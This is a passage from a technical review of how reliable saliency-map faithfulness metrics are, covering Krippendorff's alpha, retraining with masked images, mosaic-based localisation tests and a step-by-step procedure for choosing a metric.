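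The team also had three people rate the readability of all 200 concepts from 1 to 5. It measured their agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of concept pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between pairs of raters ranged from 0.74 to 0.81 for the words that activate a concept and from 0.72 to 0.77 for the words it makes more likely. The raters came from the team's institution and rarely gave a 1 or a 5, so a more varied group might agree less.

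### Agreement between metrics

In the study by Gevaert and colleagues, most pairs of different metrics had relatively low correlations on all the datasets. Versions of one metric that differed only in how they replaced the pixels had much higher correlations. The next table gives the correlations for ImageNet, with "constant" meaning the dataset mean.

| Metric | Constant and blur | Constant and random | Blur and random |
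|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, MoRF | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, LeRF | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, MoRF | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, LeRF | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| IROF, MoRF | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| IROF, LeRF | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Minimal Subset, deletion | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Minimal Subset, insertion | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The team conclude that such versions are generally redundant. Insertion with random values is the clearest exception. For Deletion, part of the agreement may have little to do with the maps, because the score is the average output rather than the fall from the output on the intact image. An image with a large intact output will therefore tend to score high whichever replacement the team use.

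Deletion and IROF are also correlated, most strongly on small images, where a segment contains only a few pixels. In a pilot study on ImageNet, the correlation was still strong enough that the team dropped Deletion and kept IROF. Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most metrics in that pilot but did much worse on IROF and on the deletion version of Minimal Subset. The team had suggested that coarse and fine-grained maps might suit different metrics. The IROF result doesn't fit that idea well, because IROF removes whole regions, which should favor Grad-CAM's coarse maps.

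The MoRF and LeRF versions of the same metric were strongly negatively correlated. The team take this to mean that the two contain largely the same information, so computing one is enough. But they don't report whether they first reversed one set of scores so that a high score was always good. If they did, the two versions disagree about which maps are good, as on CIFAR-10; if they didn't, the versions agree.

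The orders could plausibly conflict, because differences between images in how fragile the output is would raise the correlation between the raw scores rather than lower it. If they do conflict, dropping one would hide the disagreement.

Saifullah and colleagues found much more agreement between metrics, but they compared rankings of saliency methods rather than scores for single maps. They applied 13 saliency methods to four models, using eight datasets that covered document classification, word labelling and question answering. For each dataset and model, they averaged each metric's scores over the documents, ranked the methods by these averages, and calculated Spearman's rho between the rankings from different metrics. The next table gives the results for the nine faithfulness metrics.

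| Metrics | Correlation with the other faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|
| AOPC, Area Between Perturbation Curves, Faithfulness Estimation, Faithfulness Correlation, Sufficiency | Strong with one another |
| Sensitivity-N | Moderate, around 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | Weak with Faithfulness Estimation |
| Infidelity, Monotonicity | None |

The team could explain why the last two metrics differed from the others. Monotonicity gives a map 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as features are altered in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. Even a small reversal results in a 0, so most maps got that score. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to all the methods except two based on attention, the weights a model uses to combine parts of its input. A metric that gives almost every method the same score can't rank them meaningfully, so it is unlikely to correlate with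 anything. The team used only one version of Infidelity, which adds noise to the input, and other versions might do better.

Averaging probably contributes to the strong correlations among the first five metrics, since it removes much of the noise in the scores for single maps. Another likely reason is that some of the saliency methods do almost the same thing as the metrics. Feature ablation, one of the 13 methods, scores each group of features by replacing it and recording the change in the output. The metrics replace the same groups with the same values. Faithfulness Estimation, a relative of F, then correlates a method's scores with the changes in output, so feature ablation is bound to do well. Feature ablation and a similar method, occlusion, scored far higher than the others on that metric. If several metrics give these methods high scores for the same reason, their rankings will agree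 whether or not the replacement values are good.

To reduce this risk, the team tried several replacements for each kind of input and chose the one that lowered the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that a larger fall in accuracy probably came from unnatural inputs rather than lost information.

At the other extreme, RRI and UCS were nearly uncorrelated, although Schiller's team designed both to measure how reliably uncertainty reaches the map. Correlations between RRI and the two versions of UCS ranged from −0.106 to 0.087 on Wine Quality and were also close to zero on MNIST. The team conclude that the metrics capture different aspects of the property and complement each other, but the correlations could also be this low if one of the metrics didn't measure the property at all. RRI is the more doubtful metric on MNIST, where disturbed patches on average dropped in rank in the maps instead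 of rising, and where its rankings of the methods were close to random.

Li and colleagues could better answer such questions for readability because they had human ratings for comparison. The best automatic metrics measured how similar a concept's words are in the model's representation. Their Spearman correlations with the ratings were 0.70 for the words that activate a concept and 0.80 for the words it makes more likely. LLM-Score, which had failed the reliability test, reached 0.67 for the activating words but only 0.12 for the words a concept makes more likely. A reliability cut-off of 0.9 can therefore exclude a metric that tracks part of the intended property quite well.

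For faithfulness they had no human ratings and relied on the correlations between metrics. The average correlation of about 0.5 is a Kendall's tau, which is usually lower than Spearman's rho. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to a rho of about 0.69, so the agreement was considerably stronger than the 0.34 between F and MoRF for sensitivity analysis on CIFAR-10. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the predicted word and the correct word have the same score whenever the model is right. The pattern was similar in two other layers of Pythia and in one layer of GPT-2, another small language model.

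### Which CIFAR-10 results recur

Gevaert's team found the clearest repeat of the low alphas, with relatively low values for most metrics across eight datasets and three network designs. Feature flipping on MNIST has an alpha of 0.261, which is also in the CIFAR-10 range. Wine Quality is an exception, although the consistent gap between dropout and dropconnect may account for much of its higher alpha. The weak agreement between different metrics' scores for single maps also recurs. Saifullah's and Li's teams found stronger agreement, but they correlated averages over many inputs, so their results are compatible with weak agreement on single maps.

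The effect of the replacement colour was only partly replicated. Random colours sharply reduced the alpha for MoRF on CIFAR-10, but Gevaert and colleagues found that versions of a metric with different replacements generally had similar alphas. They also found a higher correlation between constant and random replacement for MoRF Deletion, 0.85 compared with 0.57 to 0.77 on CIFAR-10.

It is still unclear whether the conflict between MoRF and LeRF recurs. *DocXEval* offers some indirect evidence that it doesn't, at least for averages over many documents. In that study, the Area Between Perturbation Curves, which subtracts the MoRF curve from the LeRF curve, correlated strongly with AOPC. The correlation should have been weak if LeRF had strongly reversed the MoRF ranking of the methods.

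## Experiments that retrain the model to raise reliability

In 2023, Gomez and Mouchère changed how the network was trained, rather than comparing metrics on a given network as the studies so far had done. They suspected that the network responds chaotically to masked images because these are out of distribution, which makes the ranking of saliency methods vary arbitrarily from image to image. Training the network to handle masked images should therefore make the rankings more consistent and raise Krippendorff's alpha.

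### Three changes to training

The most direct change was to train on images masked in much the same ways as the metrics alter them. At each step, the network trained on the usual batch of images and a masked copy of it. To make the copies with little computation, the two researchers averaged the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer into a rough saliency map on a 7-by-7 grid. They picked one of four alterations at random. Two multiplied the image by the map or by its reverse, which darkened the low-scoring or high-scoring regions respectively. The other two blacked out a random number of the highest-scoring cells or blurred everything except those cells.

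The second change was adversarial training, which slightly alters the pixels of training images to mislead the network. Each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its range. Gomez and Mouchère hoped this would make the network's output change less erratically as a mask grows.

The third was to replace the usual training loss, cross-entropy, with focal loss. If $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class, cross-entropy is $-\log p$ and focal loss is

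$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

The extra factor reduces the loss on images that the network already classifies with confidence. With $\gamma = 2$, for example, the loss at $p = 0.5$ falls from 0.69 to 0.17, but at $p = 0.9$ it falls from 0.11 to 0.001. Raising confidence from 0.9 towards 1 then lowers the loss very little. Gomez and Mouchère used a version that sets $\gamma$ separately for each image to improve calibration. When a network is well calibrated, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Deletion metrics assume that confidence falls as more of the image disappears, but a badly calibrated network may stay confident or even become more confident.

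Each change is either used or left out, which gives eight settings, including the ordinary baseline. The settings that use both masked and adversarial images also have a batch of images altered in both ways.

### The measurements

Gomez and Mouchère trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in each setting on five datasets. They scored saliency maps for 200 photographs of birds, 196 of cars and 100 of aircraft, plus 105 images of the bowel and 112 of human embryos. They tested 12 saliency methods, four from each of three families: CAM methods (Grad-CAM and its relatives), backpropagation methods such as integrated gradients, and perturbation methods such as occlusion. They used eight metrics.

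| Metric | What it computes |
|---|---|
| AD | Drop in confidence when the map darkens the low-scoring regions |
| ADD | Drop in confidence when the reversed map darkens the high-scoring regions |
| DAUC and IAUC | Areas under the deletion and insertion curves |
| DC and IC | Correlation between the saliency scores and the changes in confidence along those curves |
| DC-NC and IC-NC | The same correlation when only one patch at a time is blacked out or unblurred |

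DC-NC is close to the faithfulness correlation F, with patches in place of pixels. They calculated alpha separately for every metric.

### Where alpha rose and where it fell

The next table gives the change in alpha from the baseline, averaged over all datasets and metrics. The last column covers a mixed group with one method from each family (Score-CAM, SmoothGrad and RISE).

| Setting | All 12 methods | CAM | Backpropagation | Perturbation | Mixed three |
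|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.061 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Adversarial | −0.013 | 0.048 | 0.039 | −0.008 | −0.032 |
| Focal | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.046 |
| Masked + focal | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.111 | 0.119 |
| Adversarial + focal | −0.008 | 0.072 | 0.046 | −0.013 | −0.031 |
| Masked + adversarial | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| All three | 0.083 | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.098 |

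Most of the changes are small gains. The best setting adds an average of 0.083 across all 12 methods, less than the 0.11 that the edge detector added to the alpha for MoRF on CIFAR-10. Gomez and Mouchère describe the effect of focal loss alone as strongly positive for the perturbation methods and negligible for the backpropagation methods, but the gains in the table are nearly equal for both groups.

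Individual alphas changed much more than the averages did, in both directions. On the car photographs, training on masked images with focal loss raised the alpha for ADD from 0.071 to 0.360, but lowered it from 0.606 to 0.496 for AD and from 0.527 to 0.419 for IC-NC.

The uncertainty is hard to judge because the averages have no intervals and the significance test is flawed. Gomez and Mouchère compared two networks' sets of 5,000 bootstrap alphas with a t-test or a similar test. The spread of these alphas is already the standard error, but a t-test treats the resamples as independent measurements and divides that spread by the square root of 5,000, or about 71. A difference of 4% of a standard error would then count as significant, and drawing more resamples would make even smaller differences significant. Every difference in their main comparison passed the test, but this is weak evidence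 that the networks differ.

With about 200 images and 12 methods, the standard error of alpha is probably a few hundredths at most, so the three large changes on the car photographs are unlikely to come from the choice of images. Chance differences between training runs could still explain part of these changes, since Gomez and Mouchère describe only one network per setting. Average changes as small as 0.003 or −0.008 are indistinguishable from no change.

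A further experiment on the car photographs gives better evidence that the masked images themselves matter. In the main experiment, adding a masked batch also doubled the number of losses, which could have affected training by itself. In this one, the researchers raised the weight on masked images in steps and lowered the weight on ordinary images to match. Alpha rose clearly for five of the eight metrics. For the other three, which use blur, alpha was already close to its final value when masked images had a twentieth of the total weight, perhaps because blurred images keep more information and are easier to learn from.

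One of those five was IC-NC, whose alpha had fallen on the same photographs when training also used focal loss. Focal loss may have cancelled the gain, or the two networks may have differed by chance.

### How many images a benchmark needs

After training with masked images and focal loss, ADD needs 16 car photographs instead of 118 to reach a reliability of 0.9, as calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula. But the number rises from 6 to 10 for AD and from 9 to 13 for IC-NC.

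Gomez and Mouchère instead estimated how small a random subset of the images could be and still have the same winner as the full set with 95% probability. The winner is the method that came first on the most images. The table gives the subset's size as a percentage of the full set, averaged over datasets and metrics.

| Setting | CAM | Backpropagation | Perturbation | Mixed three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
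| Baseline | 47.3 | 25.8 | 70.0 | 81.1 |
| Masked | 32.9 | 28.0 | 82.8 | 80.9 |
| Adversarial | 56.0 | 36.4 | 55.6 | 79.4 |
| Focal | 51.8 | 26.7 | 67.1 | 83.8 |
| Masked + focal | 28.5 | 22.7 | 75.6 | 75.5 |
| Adversarial + focal | 60.1 | 34.1 | 54.8 | 77.1 |
| Masked + adversarial | 53.4 | 40.2 | 73.4 | 72.4 |
| All three | 52.6 | 37.1 | 64.1 | 77.4 |

The best result was for the CAM methods, where retraining with masked images and focal loss cut the share from 47.3% to 28.5%. At least one setting lowered the share below the baseline in each of the four groups, but no single setting did so in all four. The share rose in 15 of the 28 comparisons with the baseline.

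The two tables also conflict, because within each of the three families of methods, the settings with larger gains in alpha generally needed more images, with rank correlations of about 0.8. Among the perturbation methods, masked images with focal loss gave the largest gain in alpha but increased the number of images needed. Adversarial training with focal loss did the same for the CAM methods.

This can happen because alpha depends on the whole ranking, while the number of images needed to identify the best method depends mostly on the gap between the top two. Suppose methods A and B take first and second place in random order, while C always comes third and D always comes fourth. Alpha is then about 0.9, but no number of images will show whether A or B is better. Retraining could raise alpha by making the weak methods come last more consistently, while also bringing the best two closer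 together.

In one case, the gain in reliability helped in choosing a method. On the bird photographs, RISE ranked first by DAUC among the perturbation methods for about 60% of images with the baseline model, and for more than 80% after training with masked images and focal loss.

### What the gains say about the cause

If the alphas are low because the network handles masked images badly, alpha should rise most in the settings where the network handles them best. To check this, the next table shows averages over the five datasets, calculated from the published results. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

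| Setting | Accuracy on masked images (%) | Calibration error on masked images (%) | Change in alpha, all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.5 | 15.8 | 0 |
| Masked | 63.3 | 7.2 | 0.061 |
| Adversarial | 45.0 | 17.6 | −0.013 |
| Focal | 49.6 | 11.1 | 0.032 |
| Masked + focal | 64.9 | 4.1 | 0.067 |
| Adversarial + focal | 43.7 | 12.8 | −0.008 |
| Masked + adversarial | 59.4 | 8.1 | 0.048 |
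| All three | 56.3 | 5.2 | 0.083 |

As predicted, settings with a lower calibration error almost always have a higher alpha (rank correlation −0.95). Accuracy explains alpha a little less well, since focal loss alone raised alpha while slightly lowering accuracy on masked images.

The pattern does not hold within every family. The correlation with calibration error is −0.90 for the perturbation methods, −0.14 for the backpropagation methods and zero for the CAM methods. Training on masked images alone raised alpha by 0.090 for the perturbation methods and by 0.003 for the backpropagation methods, even though the metrics were the same. Perturbation methods make their maps by altering the image, so a network that handles altered images better may give them better maps. Some of the gain may therefore come from changes in the maps rather than from less erratic metrics.

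For the CAM methods, the largest gain in reliability came from adversarial training with focal loss. This setting had the lowest accuracy on masked images, so better handling of those images can't explain the gain. Adversarial training changes what the network learns and how its output responds to small changes in the image, and it may have made the differences between these methods more consistent.

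Unfamiliar images may also bias the scores rather than mainly add noise. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that masking parts of a brain scan systematically shifted a classifier towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible. *Back to the Baseline* points out that insertion begins with an unfamiliar image and so favors the saliency methods that make it familiar to the model again in the fewest steps. Such a bias could make a metric rank the methods more consistently, so removing it could lower alpha.

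That might explain the fall for AD, though Gomez and Mouchère didn't test it. AD multiplies the image by the map, so a method whose maps have high scores nearly everywhere leaves the image almost intact and does well whether or not the maps are faithful. If a retrained network is less affected by darkened images, this advantage shrinks and the ranking becomes less consistent.

### A retrained model is a different model

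A user who plans to deploy the retrained network benefits directly from any gain in reliability but loses some accuracy. Average accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.2% to 77.3% with masked images and focal loss, and to 75.0% with all three changes. Retraining is less helpful for explaining an existing network, because the retrained network may use different features, and a map that is faithful to one may not be faithful to the other. Gomez and Mouchère didn't measure how much their networks' maps or outputs differed from the baseline's.

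Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) measured this for a milder form of retraining in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divided each image into 16 patches and briefly retrained ImageNet networks with one random patch deleted from half of the training images. Their metric deletes one patch at a time, so every test image resembles some of the training images. Because the patches are chosen at random, the holes carry no information about the class. The masks that Gomez and Mouchère used might, since they follow the content of the image.

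Retraining a ResNet-50 changed the probability of the target class by 0.049 on average, while the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, which has a different architecture, differed by 0.133. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that the retrained network still uses very similar features. But the change is more than a third of the difference between the two architectures, which is a lot for such a mild intervention.

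The rankings of the methods before and after retraining had a correlation of 0.89, so most of the order carried over. But CAM methods did best on the original network, and a version of integrated gradients did best on the retrained one. We can't tell from this which ranking is right for the original network, because retraining changed the network as well as making the test images familiar to it.

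Hesse's team also repeated the retraining with different random seeds, which Gomez and Mouchère don't report doing. The rankings correlated at 0.996 or higher. Replacing the deleted patches with random values or a blur instead of zeros gave correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking. These figures are for averages over the whole ImageNet evaluation set, not for single images, but they show that a ranking can stay nearly the same after a new training run or a change in the replacement values.

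Sridhar's team freeze the network and train a small linear correction that adjusts its outputs on masked inputs to match its predictions on the intact ones. On a set of chest X-rays, the correction reduced the shift in predicted classes from 0.17 to 0.009, while retraining reduced it to 0.027. The correction leaves the network's internal features unchanged, but the metric then scores the corrected outputs instead of the original ones. The team did not measure agreement between images, and removing a systematic shift does not necessarily raise alpha.

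## Metrics tested on image mosaics with an expected answer

Retraining and output correction both help a network cope with masked images, but a test can also avoid masking by placing whole photographs side by side. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) uses mosaics of four photographs in a two-by-two grid. Two show the target class, which the saliency map is supposed to explain, and the other two show other classes. If the network can tell the classes apart, most of the evidence for the target class should lie in the two photographs of that class. Every pixel keeps its original value, so only the borders between photographs look unfamiliar.

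The expected answer identifies whole photographs in the mosaic, not individual pixels. A map that marks the road under a car still counts as correct if the road is in the car's photograph, which avoids the main objection to comparing maps with human-drawn boxes. But the expected answer can be wrong. When Arias-Duart's team asked for the evidence for "peacock" in a mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, some of the importance fell on the round patch on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eye spots on a peacock's feathers. A map that marks this patch scores lower even if the network used it.

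Fresz and colleagues turned the idea into a set of seven metrics and tested their reliability with Krippendorff's alpha and Spearman's rho.

### From four photographs to seven metrics

The metrics are calculated from four totals. Positive importance counts as true positive (tp) on the target photographs and false positive (fp) on the other photographs. Negative importance, which marks evidence against the target class, counts as true negative (tn) on the other photographs and false negative (fn) on the target photographs. Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023) had already proposed this arrangement in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*.

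Suppose the target class is "tabby" and an invented map gives the photographs these totals, with the minus signs left off the negative scores.

| Photograph | Positive importance | Negative importance |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 40 | 5 |
| Cat 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Car 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Car 2 | 6 | 18 |

Then tp is 60, fn is 15, fp is 20 and tn is 30. The metrics use the standard formulas for measuring a classifier's performance.

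| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | tp / (tp + fp) | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | tp / (tp + fn) | 0.80 |
| Specificity | tn / (tn + fp) | 0.60 |
| False-negative rate | fn / (tp + fn) | 0.20 |
| False-positive rate | fp / (tn + fp) | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | (tp + tn) / (tp + tn + fp + fn) | 0.72 |
| F1 | 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn) | 0.77 |

By definition, the false-negative rate is 1 minus sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. Subtracting scores from 1 reverses the ranking of the methods on every mosaic, which doesn't affect alpha. The seven columns of alphas that Fresz's team published therefore contain only five different results.

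Arias-Duart and colleagues first proposed precision, under the name Focus. It excludes negative scores, so it works for every saliency method. A map unrelated to the classes should score about 0.5, because the target photographs fill half the mosaic. When Arias-Duart and colleagues tested this with Grad-CAM on mosaics of cats and dogs, mean precision was 0.94 for a trained network and 0.49 for the same network with random weights. In a similar test on three networks, randomising only the top layer lowered precision to about 0.5. These results are evidence of validity, at least for precision, because they show that the score depends on what the network has learned.

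They also found that precision tended to be higher when the two target photographs were next to each other, especially in the top row. Both teams therefore place the photographs at random.

### Networks, methods and mosaics

Fresz's team compared eight saliency methods on two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet50 and the smaller VGG11. Layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP, integrated gradients and B-cos can give negative scores. LIME, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad gave only positive scores, so the team evaluated them on precision alone. B-cos maps come from a network with modified layers and its own weights, so comparing B-cos with the other methods also means comparing different networks, a problem the team acknowledges.

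They made three sets of mosaics:

- The easy set pairs "tabby" with "sports car". The team expected nearly perfect scores.
- The hard set pairs two similar breeds, the Bernese mountain dog and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. The team expected the networks to fail to separate them and the scores to be close to random.
- The ImageNet set has ten mosaics for each of the 1,000 classes, with two photographs of the target class and two from other classes chosen at random.

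The easy and hard sets have 200 mosaics each, 100 for each target class.

The team did not train the networks further for these classes, so a network might not recognise what was in a mosaic. On the easy set, each of the two classes was among ResNet50's top five predictions for about three quarters of the mosaics, but among VGG11's for just over half. *How to Probe* (2025) is stricter, building its grids only from photographs that the network classifies correctly and with the most confidence.

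Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, go further and give each photograph its own output layers, disconnected from the other photographs, so evidence for a class can't come from the wrong photograph. However, gradient-based methods score almost perfectly in this test because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero.

### How consistent the rankings were

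The table gives the alphas for the five distinct metrics. The first column of values covers all eight methods, and the other columns cover the four that can give negative scores.

| Mosaics | Network | Precision, 8 methods | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and cars | ResNet50 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Mountain dogs | ResNet50 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
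| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Cats and cars | VGG11 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Mountain dogs | VGG11 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | VGG11 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Most of these values exceed 0.48, the highest alpha in the CIFAR-10 experiment. On ImageNet with ResNet50, they range from 0.49 to 0.85. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the metrics are consistent enough to help a user choose between methods.

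They also report that the rankings become more consistent as the classes become easier to distinguish. This is true of precision but not of sensitivity, whose alpha is highest on the mountain dogs with both networks.

### Near-perfect reliability on the mountain dogs

If the scores on the mountain dogs were close to random, the rankings should be too, and alpha should be low. Alpha is low for precision (0.24 with ResNet50), but it is 0.98 for sensitivity, which means that the four methods rank in the same order on nearly every mosaic. If the exceptions only swapped the same two neighbouring methods, about 95% of the mosaics would need identical rankings to produce an alpha that high.

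The likely reason is that the methods differ in how much negative importance they ever assign. This is an inference from the formulas and the published results, not a finding of the paper. Suppose a map pays no attention to the breeds, so that half of its positive importance and half of its negative importance fall on the target photographs. Let $q$ be the share of all its importance that is positive. Then

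$$\text{precision} = \text{accuracy} = 0.5, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = q, \qquad \text{specificity} = 1 - q, \qquad F_1 = \frac{q}{q + 0.5}$$

Four invented methods with different values of $q$ would get these scores.

| Positive share $q$ | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
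| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of these methods has found the right dogs, but sensitivity and specificity rank them in a fixed order. Precision and accuracy give them all the same score, so small chance variations between mosaics would decide the ranking. F1 scores also depend on $q$, but they are so close together that chance would often reorder them. Alpha should therefore be high for sensitivity and specificity, low for precision and accuracy, and in between for F1. The alphas for the mountain dogs follow this pattern with both networks.

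The observations Fresz's team report about the maps also fit. B-cos assigns hardly any negative importance, while integrated gradients balances positive and negative importance well. The team note that the excess of positive importance is greatest when the classes are hard to distinguish, and suggest that all four photographs in these mosaics may count as evidence for both breeds. In that case, a faithful map should mark all four dogs, and the expected answer would be wrong.

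B-cos alone can't account for the alpha of 0.98. If it always came first and the other three methods came in random order, alpha would be 0.6. To reach 0.98, the other three must also have kept an almost constant order among themselves, with an average rank correlation of about 0.95.

If the wrong two photographs in each mosaic had been marked as the target, sensitivity would have been the positive share of the importance on those photographs, fp / (fp + tn), which is the false-positive rate under the correct labels. The alpha of that rate on the mountain dogs is 0.96 with ResNet50. Scoring the maps against the wrong photographs would therefore have given almost the same reliability as scoring them against the right ones.

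Sensitivity on the mountain dogs is thus highly reliable but not valid. By the same reasoning, sensitivity and specificity should rank the methods in opposite orders there, each with almost perfect consistency. A user who relied on alpha to choose between metrics could pick either one, and so could end up with either the first or the last method on the list.

Fresz's team describe a score of 0.5 as random guessing for all their metrics, but the chance level for sensitivity is $q$, which differs from method to method. Subtracting the false-positive rate from sensitivity would remove this effect, because the difference is zero for any map that ignores the classes. For the invented tabby map, the difference is 0.40.

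### Whether the methods find the same mosaics difficult

The correlations between methods' precision scores show the opposite pattern to precision's alpha. On the cats and cars with ResNet50, the highest correlation was 0.54, most were close to zero and some were negative. On the mountain dogs, some were much higher, and the correlation between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ was close to 1.

Fresz's team conclude that the methods tend to work individually but that some fail jointly. The low correlations on the easy mosaics are only weak evidence that different methods struggle with different mosaics, because several methods may score close to the maximum on most of the easy ones. However, the team report a wide spread of scores on every dataset.

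The high correlations on the mountain dogs may have little to do with how difficult a mosaic is to explain. If the network treats the two breeds alike, a map will mark whichever dogs are largest or clearest. All the methods that find dogs will then have high precision when those dogs happen to belong to the target breed and low precision when they don't, so their scores will correlate. The effect of position that Arias-Duart's team found could also make the scores correlate. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ compute their maps from the same layer of the network, so some agreement between them is unsurprising.

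### Are the metrics mostly reliable?

Fresz and colleagues conclude that their metrics are reliable in most cases but don't name a cut-off. With the 0.65 that Tomsett's team mention, 24 of the 42 alphas for the seven metrics pass (57%), or 15 of 30 (50%) without the duplicate columns. Five of those 15 come from the mountain dogs, where the high values probably reflect the share of positive importance.

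Averages over many mosaics look more reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, even with the lowest alpha in the table, 0.14, averaging over 56 mosaics gives a reliability of 0.9, and each set has at least 200. The average rankings should therefore be reproducible on new mosaics of the same kind with the same network.

A high alpha on the easy mosaics may also not help much in choosing between the best methods. Arias-Duart and colleagues ran a similar test on cats and dogs with a smaller ResNet. Layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and Grad-CAM all had a mean precision of about 0.97, Grad-CAM++ had 0.75, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had about 0.50. If these three groups ranked in the same order on every mosaic but the order within each group was random, the average rank correlation between mosaics would still be 0.86. That is close to the 0.88 that Fresz's team found for precision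 on cats and cars.

Variation between networks is a more serious limitation. On the easy mosaics, the alpha for precision over all eight methods falls from 0.88 with ResNet50 to 0.56 with VGG11. VGG11 recognised the classes less often, which may partly explain the drop. The ranking of methods also changes. On the ImageNet mosaics, LIME had the highest mean precision with ResNet50 but ranked fifth with VGG11, where Grad-CAM came first.

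The rankings of methods also usually differed between metrics, though Fresz's team compared them only by eye. B-cos, for example, did well on precision and sensitivity on ImageNet, but its specificity was close to zero. The team recommends layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP for ImageNet, but with reservations, since no method had a mean specificity above 0.6 with ResNet50.

They also point out that the metrics are easy to game. A map that marks a single pixel would get perfect scores while explaining almost nothing. The pixel has to lie in a target photograph, but if a method usually finds the right photographs, keeping only its highest-scoring pixel would often be enough. Precision, sensitivity, accuracy and F1 would then all be 1, and specificity would be undefined because its denominator, the importance on the other photographs, would be zero. The problem would not show up in alpha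 either, because a method that consistently placed its pixel in a target photograph would rank at or near the top on every mosaic.

Real methods can benefit from the same weakness to a lesser degree, because precision does not penalize leaving out evidence. For example, Arias-Duart's team kept only the five most important segments of each LIME map, which may have raised LIME's precision, but neither team tested this.

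The form of a map can affect other localisation metrics too. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. When several pixels tie for the highest score, some versions count a hit if any of them lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that this rule favours LIME and KernelSHAP, which give every pixel in a segment the same score. Choosing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of their advantage. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) points out that a map with the same score everywhere would get a perfect score under the lenient rule. On a mosaic, that map would get a precision of only 0.5, though a map that highlights a single pixel could still exploit precision.

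## Using the checks to choose a metric

People use faithfulness metrics to make two decisions. A developer may want to choose one saliency method for a model and use it on every future input. A doctor looking at a single scan wants to know whether its saliency map is faithful, or which of several maps is most faithful. A metric can be good enough for choosing a method but useless for judging one map, so the two decisions need different checks.

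### Which coefficient matters for which decision

To choose a method, the developer needs a reliable average ranking, which depends on both alpha and the number of images. The developer should also compare average rankings across different metrics and across replacement values, which the internal consistency check doesn't do.

Alpha is the right coefficient if the doctor uses the method that did best over a whole dataset. A doctor who scores several maps of the same scan needs to know whether the difference between the scores would recur on a second run and whether other metrics rank the maps the same way.

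A high inter-method correlation, such as the 0.67 for MoRF on CIFAR-10, is a warning when judging whether a single map's score is good, because the score may depend more on the image than on the map. Subtracting the AOPC of random removal on the same image should remove part of this effect.

### A procedure, with the CIFAR-10 figures

The steps below combine published advice with the earlier calculations about noise and averaging. The alphas are for the four real saliency methods, without the edge detector.

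1. Score every method's maps on a few hundred images, using your own model and data, and keep the score for each image. Choose metrics that fit how you will use the maps. AOPC depends only on the order of the saliency scores, while F also depends on their sizes.
2. Compute alpha for each metric, with a bootstrap interval over the images. Do this for the real methods alone and again with a baseline that ignores the model. For MoRF with the dataset mean and 100 removals, alpha was 0.37, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.39. That interval is narrow because there were 10,000 images. With 64 images, a 95% interval would have run from roughly 0.22 to 0.52.
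3. Set the number of images with the Spearman-Brown formula. With the dataset mean, a reliability of 0.9 takes 16 images for MoRF, 31 for LeRF and 216 for F. Use more if the two best methods are close. If one beats the other on 55% of images, it takes about 270 images for the better method to win a majority 95% of the time.
4. Repeat the scoring with at least one other replacement value. On CIFAR-10, changing from the dataset mean to random colours lowered the alpha for MoRF to 0.13 and changed the best method from gradient times input to SHAP.
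5. Repeat any random step, such as drawing replacement colours or choosing pixels for F. Two runs are enough for a first estimate of test-retest reliability. To find out whether the metric can choose between two maps of one image, correlate the difference between their scores across the two runs.
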